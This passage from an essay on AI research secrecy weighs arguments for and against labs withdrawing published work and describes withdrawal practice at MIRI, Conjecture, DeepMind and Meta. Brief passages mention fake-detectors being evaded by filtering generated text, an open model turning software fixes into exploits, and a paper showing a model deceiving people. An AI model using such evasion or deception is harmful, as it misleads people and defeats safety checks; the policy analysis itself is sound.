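The researchers whose opinions were collected disagreed. Stephen Casper and Neel Nanda both thought that if work is too risky to publish, it is often better not to do it at all. Nanda opposed secrecy because the field needs many more people, and he thought newcomers worry about the problem far too much. Another contributor thought a real solution would require so much understanding of language models that large improvements in capability would probably follow. He wanted researchers to set up confidentiality agreements early, while there was still time to get used to them.

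None of these arguments gives much support to withdrawing published papers. Lewis and colleagues warn that imposing secrecy late can be counterproductive. A public row about whether researchers should have released something spreads the information and rewards anyone seeking notoriety. Bostrom adds that a society can often avoid a hazard by investing less in discovering certain things, without suppressing anything. Someone can consistently think that AI researchers publish far too much and that they should hardly ever try to withdraw what they have published.

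### When publication helps defenders

Information about an attack can also help people prevent it. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, defenders gain most from a publication if they didn't already know about the problem, if more people start working on it as a result, if an effective solution exists, and if that solution can easily reach everyone.

Software flaws often meet these conditions. Programmers can usually fix one within weeks, and computers install the fix automatically. Other flaws are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks in every affected building, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Nuclear research is a more extreme case, because the design of a machine for enriching uranium doesn't help anyone build better protection against a bomb.

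Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI misuse is often more like the locks. AI that imitates people exploits habits that are useful and hard to change. Criminals once used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the phone, and no software patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Software that detects fakes may not help either, since it might have to listen to everyone's calls and would sometimes flag genuine ones. Attackers can also run the detector themselves and discard whatever it catches. When Grover's developers filtered its articles this way, the remaining ones were harder to detect unless the detector was also trained on many of them.

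They tentatively conclude that in a significant fraction of AI cases, publishing would do more to help misuse than to prevent it. Their conclusion covers only deliberate misuse and leaves out the scientific and economic benefits of publication, which they expect to be large. It also dates from 2020, and AI models now attack software as well as people. Software is easier to defend because fixes are easy to distribute. But an open model has already turned fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received them, so this advantage may depend on how quickly people update.

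Withdrawing a paper harms defenders less than never publishing it, because the warning has already gone out. In 2001, Australian scientists reported that adding a gene to the mousepox virus let it kill vaccinated mice, and people feared that someone might do the same with smallpox. Lewis and colleagues record that some experts thought the paper was useful because it showed that a vaccine alone wouldn't be enough and prompted work on drugs. Those experts would have remembered the warning even if the paper had been withdrawn. Withdrawal hurts defenders more when they need the details, for example to test whether a drug or a detector works.

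### Arguments for openness

Secrecy reduces the number of people who can notice a mistake. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in April 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He expected that the first company to build AGI would hide it for some months, leaving a few dozen people to judge whether it was safe. He estimated that ten to a thousand times as much brainpower would go into checking the evidence if outsiders could examine it.

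Kokotajlo used to think that openness would make competitors race harder. He changed his mind because he came to think that competitors would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that China's government would probably find out through spying. He pointed out that the Manhattan Project kept its work secret from the US Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

This reasoning is weaker for other competitors. American companies and developers of open models probably can't spy on each other as well as a government can, so a published method could still save them months. Kokotajlo wanted the public to know what the latest systems could do, companies to publish their arguments for thinking them safe, and at least ten thousand outside researchers to have monitored access to the models. He didn't ask for everything to be public, and he would still keep the weights away from terrorists. A lab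 following this advice could withdraw a training recipe but not a paper showing how its model deceives people.

Secrecy also slows independent safety research. One reader of Soares's post objected that Soares imagined interpretability as a series of insights, when much of it consists of tools, which improve because thousands of people use them, complain and make small changes. That reader would accept AI capabilities being six months more advanced in five years if everyone could then look inside their own models fairly easily. Whether this is a good trade depends on how dangerous the extra six months of progress would be, and Soares would presumably judge it differently.

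A trusted network might preserve some of these benefits, but few people have worked out how to run one. When a commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post asked how it would work across several organisations, the advocate of closure who had suggested it admitted that they mostly meant a single research group. Such a network would leave out independent researchers and anyone else the group hasn't heard of. If a lab withdraws a result these people were building on, they may spend months repeating work that someone has already done.

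Withdrawing a technique can also concentrate power, because the lab that withdraws it usually still has it. If the lab keeps using the technique while others find it harder to get, the withdrawal slows its competitors but not the lab itself. Kokotajlo once thought the best protection was for responsible people to build AGI first. He now thinks that even well-meaning people would be tempted to abuse so much power, and that the rest of society needs to know enough to prevent it.

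Bostrom raises the related suspicion that policies restricting information have often served special interests. He quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who thought that people with access to secrets use them to get ahead and so come to see publication as a threat. Kantrowitz believed that secrecy leads to corruption and waste because insiders no longer have to justify their decisions to anyone else. Because the benefits of secrecy appear immediately and the harms build up slowly, people are tempted to keep secrets for too long. Nonlinear's researcher noted that Kantrowitz's essay gives no examples, and that private companies routinely keep product development secret without failing in the way he describes.

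An AI company can cite danger as an excuse for withdrawing research when it wants to protect a commercial advantage. Outsiders can't see its motives, but they can check whether the company gives anything up. A company that stops using the technique, or shares it with safety researchers at a rival, is more believable than one that deletes the paper and uses the method in its next product. Casper goes further, arguing that only people who don't stand to profit from risky research should work on it. Few AI companies could meet that standard, but they could let someone without a financial stake decide whether a withdrawal is really about safety.

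## How to tighten a project in practice

A lab that regrets making a project public can often leave the published results up and keep only later work private. Several organisations have done this, some for fear of dangerous AI and others for fear of competitors.

### Splitting a secret project off a public one

Conjecture gave its staff the example of a researcher on a public project who thinks of new experiments but suspects that a few could make AI systems more capable. Conjecture suggested that the researcher talk privately to the project lead or the infohazard coordinator, and assume the experiments are risky if nobody can tell whether they are. The company could then start a secret project to find out how dangerous they are.

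If the experiments turned out to be safe, Conjecture could make them public under its usual release rules. If they were dangerous, they would stay secret and the public project would continue without them. Conjecture would make the original project secret only if the new direction was dangerous enough, presumably because the published part could then lead readers directly to it.

In a companion example, the researcher thinks the experiments would help with alignment and are very unlikely to increase capabilities. Staff could then discuss them normally, because there is always some small chance of harm and a policy has to be practical. Conjecture didn't give a number for how small the chance had to be, so two colleagues could easily disagree about which example applied.

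After a split, the same people often work on both projects and have to remember which facts belong to which project. If they add a feature to the public code that only the secret experiments need, an attentive reader may wonder what it is for. It is safer to give the secret team its own copy of the code and send no changes back to the public version.

### MIRI's change of default

In its *2018 Update* (2018), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) introduced a policy of "nondisclosed-by-default" research, which closed most of its future work at once. Most results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because publication would have a specific safety benefit. MIRI didn't try to take back earlier work, and in the same announcement it recommended some of its published write-ups to newcomers.

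MIRI was trying to clarify the basic concepts behind alignment and couldn't predict where a clearer understanding would lead. The results might resemble interval arithmetic, which tracks errors by calculating with upper and lower bounds but doesn't make any computer faster. Or they might resemble probability theory, which was central to the discovery of programs that can recognise a picture of a cat, though it can't do so by itself. MIRI wanted to publish harmless results widely, but expected that it could take a very long time to tell which ones were harmless.

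It also thought secrecy would speed up its own research. Its staff had been avoiding some ideas because they felt they had to work out the dangers of each one before mentioning it. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. The policy let them share an idea with colleagues first and assess its dangers before releasing it. A lab that withdraws a paper years later doesn't get this benefit for that paper, because its researchers have already done the thinking.

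MIRI expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks. It would be harder to recruit, raise money, get feedback and help researchers elsewhere, and other people might waste time rediscovering what MIRI already knew. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called the policy the most extreme reaction to potentially dangerous research it had seen. MIRI's safety reason is fairly easy to believe, since it was a nonprofit that expected secrecy to make fundraising harder.

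It is hard to judge whether the policy worked, because the best evidence would be the research MIRI didn't publish. MIRI later shifted its focus to policy and outreach. A reader of *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* welcomed the change and wondered whether staff recruited for technical work could adapt.

### DeepMind's embargo

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former staff, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reported that DeepMind held back certain papers for six months and required researchers to get several approvals.

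The reported motive was commercial. According to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), DeepMind applied the embargo to "strategic" papers about generative AI, which produces text and images. One researcher quoted there could not imagine the lab releasing "the transformer papers" now. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and nearly all of today's language models use this design, including those of Google's competitors.

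An embargo is much easier than a withdrawal because there are no outside copies to find. A six-month embargo is also longer than the four months by which open models have recently trailed closed ones on average, so a technique may have lost much of its competitive value by the time outsiders read about it. The head of Iris.ai, a European startup, complained that the restrictions would slow AI innovation. People who share Conjecture's fears would count that as a benefit, so a lab that adopts the same rule for commercial reasons would still do roughly what they want.

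### Meta's closed model and its return to open ones

After letting people download its Llama models for about three years, Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026 without publishing the weights. Fortune (2026) reported that Muse Spark ran in Meta's own apps, and that selected partners could try it in a "private preview" by sending questions to Meta's computers. Meta did not need to recall the Llama models people already had, and it hoped to open later versions of Muse Spark.

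The Next Web (2026) interpreted the closure as commercial, because an open release would have shown rivals how Meta had improved its design. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, gave a safety reason, telling Bloomberg that the model had triggered warnings during early training, "particularly around bio risk", according to Telecom Live's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy*. In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta judged the remaining risks acceptable for use within Meta AI, its assistant. This is compatible with Wang's account, because a company can supervise its own assistant but not a model running on other people's computers.

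Meta then began to release open models again. In August, it released Muse Glimmer, a group of open models small enough for a laptop and trained to imitate Muse Spark (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’*). It also promised to open a version of Muse Spark itself, which it released on 15 October, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026) reports that Meta gave this version extra safety training because people can modify open weights, and that Meta said it had passed the company's release criteria.

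The half-year delay and the extra safety training that followed fit Wang's explanation. But Meta also had a commercial reason to reopen, and Nolan suggests that it was trying to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of its rivals'. The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was meanwhile arguing that safety comes from checks and balances rather than restricted access, although he admitted in an interview with the publication Sources that Meta doesn't open everything. The dates alone don't show which motive mattered more. Test results showing how much biological help the model gave before and after the extra training would be better evidence.

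Whatever its motive, Meta could open Muse Spark in October because it had kept it closed in April. It couldn't have done the reverse.

### Carrying out a withdrawal

Closing future work isn't enough if the published files are themselves dangerous. A lab considering a withdrawal should begin by listing *what is public and who has it*. Besides the paper, code, data and weights, it should look for slides, recorded talks, shared documents and forum posts. It should save GitHub's list of forks before making the repository private, because the change separates the repository from its public forks. The list should also include co-authors at other organisations, who may have copies and may not agree to the withdrawal. Conjecture wanted a judge whom both organisations trusted to settle disputes over releasing joint work, and disputes over withdrawing it need one just as much.

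If strangers are downloading a file that seems dangerous, the lab should work through this list in an hour rather than a week. It can take the file down that evening and restore it the next day if the file turns out to be safe.

The lab then has to decide which part of the work matters to the people it is worried about. If that part is an idea that a strong competitor has already read, the lab should leave the old work online. Many proposed withdrawals should be dropped for this reason.

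If the lab goes ahead, it can *restrict everything it hosts*. Making a repository private is usually better than deleting it, because the lab keeps the full history and can reopen the project later. Shared documents are easy to overlook. Conjecture warned its staff that text deleted from a Google document stays in its editing history, and told them to share such documents only with named people and in a form that hides the history.

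A lab that withdraws a dataset should also check whether it has trained its own models on the data, because those models keep much of what made the data useful. Luccioni and colleagues describe a settlement between the US Federal Trade Commission and Ever, a photo app company that had trained face recognition on its customers' pictures without properly telling them. Ever had to delete the photos and videos of people who had closed their accounts, as well as the models it had built from users' pictures.

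*Contacting people who have copies* takes more judgement. The lab should first contact websites that host copies, because each can stop many new downloads. The more individual users it messages, the more likely it is that one of them will share the message. By Conjecture's formula, if each recipient is 99% reliable, there is an 82% chance that 20 recipients will all keep the message to themselves, but only a 2% chance that 400 will. So the lab can write confidentially to a few collaborators, but it should treat a message to every user as a public announcement.

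Even a single conversation can draw attention to something the listener had barely noticed. Conjecture told staff that if they let something slip to an outsider, they should talk to the project lead and the coordinator before asking the outsider to keep it secret.

The lab should also *record who knows*. Conjecture's access documents can do this for staff and close collaborators, with a separate list for people who have left the project but still know about it. For work that used to be public, the document should also list known outside copies and give a rough guess at how many others exist. Otherwise, someone who joins two years later may assume that only the listed people know about the work, and rely on secrecy it doesn't have.

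Staff may find the change difficult. Conjecture thought people were more likely to leak if their main project was secret, if it ran for a long time, or if their trusted friends were outside the circle. Someone whose public project becomes secret may have been discussing it with friends for years. Conjecture considered giving such people some open work, or a confidant who would know only the project's outline. It also wanted staff to report mistakes quickly, and promised not to fire anyone for raising a concern in good faith, except after a particularly egregious leak.

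Before removing anything, the lab should *decide what to say* if somebody asks, because people tend to improvise badly when a journalist calls. It should also *set a date for review*. Conjecture planned to have project leaders check their access documents every quarter. A quarterly check seems about right for AI research, since others may catch up in four months. The reviewer should find out whether anyone has published the same result, how many copies are circulating, and whether the people who needed the delay have used it. If the secrecy no longer protects anything, the lab can at least let its staff talk about the work again.

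### Removing a part, or limiting who gets the whole

A lab can sometimes remove only the dangerous part of a project and leave the rest public. OpenAI did something similar before releasing an open model in 2025. It removed harmful text, especially text about dangerous biology, from the training data, using filters it had built for GPT-4o, a closed model. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI's description of the filtering. Users still got a working language model, but had to look elsewhere for the missing knowledge.

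Partial redaction is harder once a project is public, because anyone with the old version can compare it with the new one and see what was removed. If a lab deletes one appendix from a paper, it shows everyone who has the original which part it wanted to hide. Partial redaction is therefore best done before release, or when very few people have the original. The lab could hide the change in a larger revision, but then it shouldn't describe the revision as just a tidy-up.

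The other option is managed access. Meta's private preview of Muse Spark in 2026 is a commercial example. The partners Meta chose could use the model without receiving its weights, so Meta could have cut off any of them at any time. A lab that withdraws a model could offer its former users the same arrangement. Because they would still have a working service, they would have less reason to look for a copy or upload their own.

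Datasets and code are harder to restrict, because an approved user often needs the files. The owner can ask what each applicant wants to do, set a time limit, and require secure storage, but must then rely on the applicant to comply. Secure storage does little to protect a paper, because an approved reader will remember the main points.

### The case for a public notice

After studying datasets that had disappeared without explanation, Luccioni and colleagues proposed a standard way of withdrawing one. The owner would publish a report, which they illustrated with an invented dataset called FaceFeels. It contains six million pictures of faces, collected from the web without consent to train software that recognises emotions. Its makers decide to withdraw it because of privacy concerns and doubts about whether faces reveal emotions reliably. The report has six parts:

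- *Reasons.* The makers explain what is wrong with the data and admit that the removal will disrupt some people's work.
- *Plan.* They email everyone who downloaded the data and ask them to stop using it. They also ask another website to remove its copy and put up a notice.
- *Appeals.* Users have 30 days to object or ask for more time, and the makers answer within 15 days.
- *Timeline.* The data goes offline 30 days after the announcement.
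- *Later access.* The makers keep a complete copy for approved researchers who study fairness or audit existing systems. They won't approve anyone who wants to train face or emotion recognition.
- *Publication check.* Conferences ask authors to confirm that they haven't used withdrawn data without permission.

FaceFeels required people to apply with a university email address before downloading it, so its makers have a list of users they can contact. An owner who allowed anonymous downloads has no such list.

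Each dataset would also have a permanent identifier, like those journals use for articles, so that an old link would still lead to the report after the data was gone. In one study of computer vision datasets, only about 3% had one. Finally, a large conference or professional society would run a public register of withdrawn datasets, where researchers could check a dataset before using it and report problems with other datasets.

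This would have helped with MS-Celeb-1M, whose users couldn't learn from its empty web page that they should stop using it. For dangerous material, though, parts of the plan would do harm, because thirty days' notice gives everyone a month to download a copy. An appeal is still a good idea, but the owner should close access first and hear objections afterwards, as the US National Archives does when an agency wants to reclassify a record. Luccioni and colleagues allow shorter timelines where harm is continuing.

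### Notice or silence

A public register of withdrawn research is also a convenient list for anyone looking for dangerous research. Conjecture wanted its staff to draw as little attention as possible to anything they made secret, so it is unlikely to have wanted to send a conference its reasons for withdrawing a paper.

Luccioni and colleagues assumed in good faith that most researchers who use a withdrawn dataset don't know that its owner has withdrawn it, or why. Conjecture was worried about people who would use the information once they noticed it. A withdrawal notice stops many of those researchers, but it also helps the people Conjecture was worried about by drawing their attention to the information.

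A rough comparison makes the choice clearer. Suppose that a notice persuades *K* users to stop, each of whom would otherwise have done an amount of harm *a*. It also leads *E* extra people to find and exploit the material, each doing harm *b*. The notice is better than silence if

$$K \times a > E \times b$$

Suppose a notice about a face dataset persuades 200 research groups to stop using it but attracts five people who misuse it. Silence is better only if each misuser does more than 40 times as much harm as an ordinary research group. Honest users of a program that breaks into computers do almost no harm with it, so even one extra attacker makes a notice about it a mistake, unless the notice also helps people defend themselves.

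| Withdrawn material | Who does the harm | What a notice would do | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of people who didn't consent | Mostly researchers unaware of the problem | Many would stop | A public notice with reasons |
| A medical model that gives wrong advice | Users who trust it | Most would stop | The most prominent notice possible |
| A faster way to train neural networks | Engineers with ordinary motives | Few would stop, and others would hear of it | Silence, with private messages to a few people |
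| A program for attacking software | People looking for such tools | Hardly any would stop, and more would look | Silence in public, with private warnings to hosts and defenders |

The training method is the case Conjecture cared about most. The engineers who would use it aren't malicious, but they are unlikely to comply with a notice, because a faster method saves their employer money and most of them probably don't agree that faster AI progress is harmful. So a notice would mainly advertise the method. Some individuals might still respond to a private explanation, as Leahy did when he withheld his copy of GPT-2.

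A lab gains less from staying silent about a removal once people have noticed it. If a famous lab's repository disappears and a technical forum is already discussing it, a notice would do little further damage, so the lab may as well tell honest users what to do with their copies. A lab can write the notice in advance and publish it only if the removal attracts attention.

Luccioni and colleagues also accepted that an owner might delay the details or leave some out when disclosure would cause further harm. Security researchers do this when they report a flaw to a software company and publish the details later, often after the company has fixed it. The comparison works for an attack that a patch can stop, but less well for a training method, whose details may never become harmless.

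The register could also work without a public list. Its operator could store a digital fingerprint of each withdrawn file, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Someone who already had a file could submit its fingerprint to learn whether the owner wanted people to stop using it, but nobody could browse the register for ideas. The register would miss derivatives, since changing a single character changes the fingerprint. It would also help only people who checked it, so conferences would still need to require checking.

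### Staying honest about a withdrawal

Conjecture used the term "meta-honesty" for its rule that staff should admit to having secrets if asked, but not volunteer that they have them. If a researcher from another organisation asked at a conference what the company was working on, an employee could describe the public projects and say there were others they didn't discuss.

This is harder when someone asks why a particular repository is gone. Conjecture sometimes allowed what it called a "hard no", in which staff say that something is infohazardous and they won't discuss it further. For a withdrawn project, that answer confirms that the work is hazardous, which the lab hoped people wouldn't notice. The lab could instead give the same answer about every removal: "We've stopped distributing this, and we don't comment on our reasons."

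Refusing to explain a removal protects dangerous projects only if the lab also refuses to explain harmless removals. In the earlier calculation with invented numbers, an outsider who saw a repository disappear could put the chance that it was dangerous at about 20%. If the lab explained every harmless removal and refused to explain the dangerous ones, each refusal would raise that estimate to 100%. If it never explained any removal, the estimate would stay at 20%, but for every dangerous project the lab protected, the users of four harmless ones would get no explanation.

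A lab can't decently stay silent about errors, however, because people may be relying on them. Suppose that half of the harmless removals are corrections and the lab explains those. An unexplained removal is then dangerous with probability

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.5}{0.01 \times 0.5 + 0.99 \times 0.01} \approx 0.34$$

So being honest about mistakes makes the remaining silence more revealing, raising the chance from 20% to 34% in this example. That seems reasonable, since otherwise people would keep using work that the lab knows is wrong.

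Inventing a harmless reason would hide more, but it would be a lie. Users who are told that a lab has merely stopped maintaining a model may see no harm in keeping and sharing their copies. If the truth comes out, they will also have less reason to believe the lab the next time it says something is safe.

### Scientific correction and public accountability

Removing a paper quietly doesn't conflict with scientific correction if the work is true, because its readers have no false belief to correct. But other papers may depend on it, and their readers can no longer check the original. The owner could leave a sealed copy with someone outside the lab who would let approved reviewers examine it. Luccioni and colleagues suggest that university libraries and ethics boards could help manage withdrawn datasets. These institutions could also help manage withdrawn papers if their security were good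 enough.

Some work is both dangerous and partly wrong. A paper might describe an effective way to attack AI models and also claim, mistakenly, that a certain defence stops the attack. The lab should publicly correct that claim, even if the correction brings the paper new readers, because people may be relying on the defence. It can do so without repeating how the attack works.

Accountability is harder because outsiders have to judge a decision without seeing the reasons for it. Conjecture published its policy partly so that others could shame the company for breaking it, but they had no way to check a particular secret against the policy. Conjecture required outside review before it released work, but not before it made public work secret. It could have asked the same reviewers to look at both.

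Publication reviews can suppress research for reasons other than safety. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said DeepMind had held back work that showed Google's models performing worse, as well as work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. If the same managers ran a safety review in private, they would have another way to bury such results.

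An outside reviewer could read the full reasons for each withdrawal soon after it happens, and could require the lab to publish them if its real motive was to avoid embarrassment. The lab could also publish a yearly count of its withdrawals, as US agencies agreed to do after the audit of the National Archives. Luccioni and colleagues point out that if an American company publicly promises to follow their framework, regulators can generally enforce the promise under consumer protection law. Regulators might also be able to enforce a promise to submit every quiet removal to an outside reviewer.

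Even with a reviewer, a lab shouldn't quietly remove evidence about the dangers of its own products. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that 60 lawmakers made this accusation in August 2025 because the company had been late to publish a safety report on its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. Without the report, they couldn't check whether the company had kept its safety promises. If such a report contained instructions that could help an attacker, the company could remove those pages, say that it had done so, and leave the test results and conclusions public.
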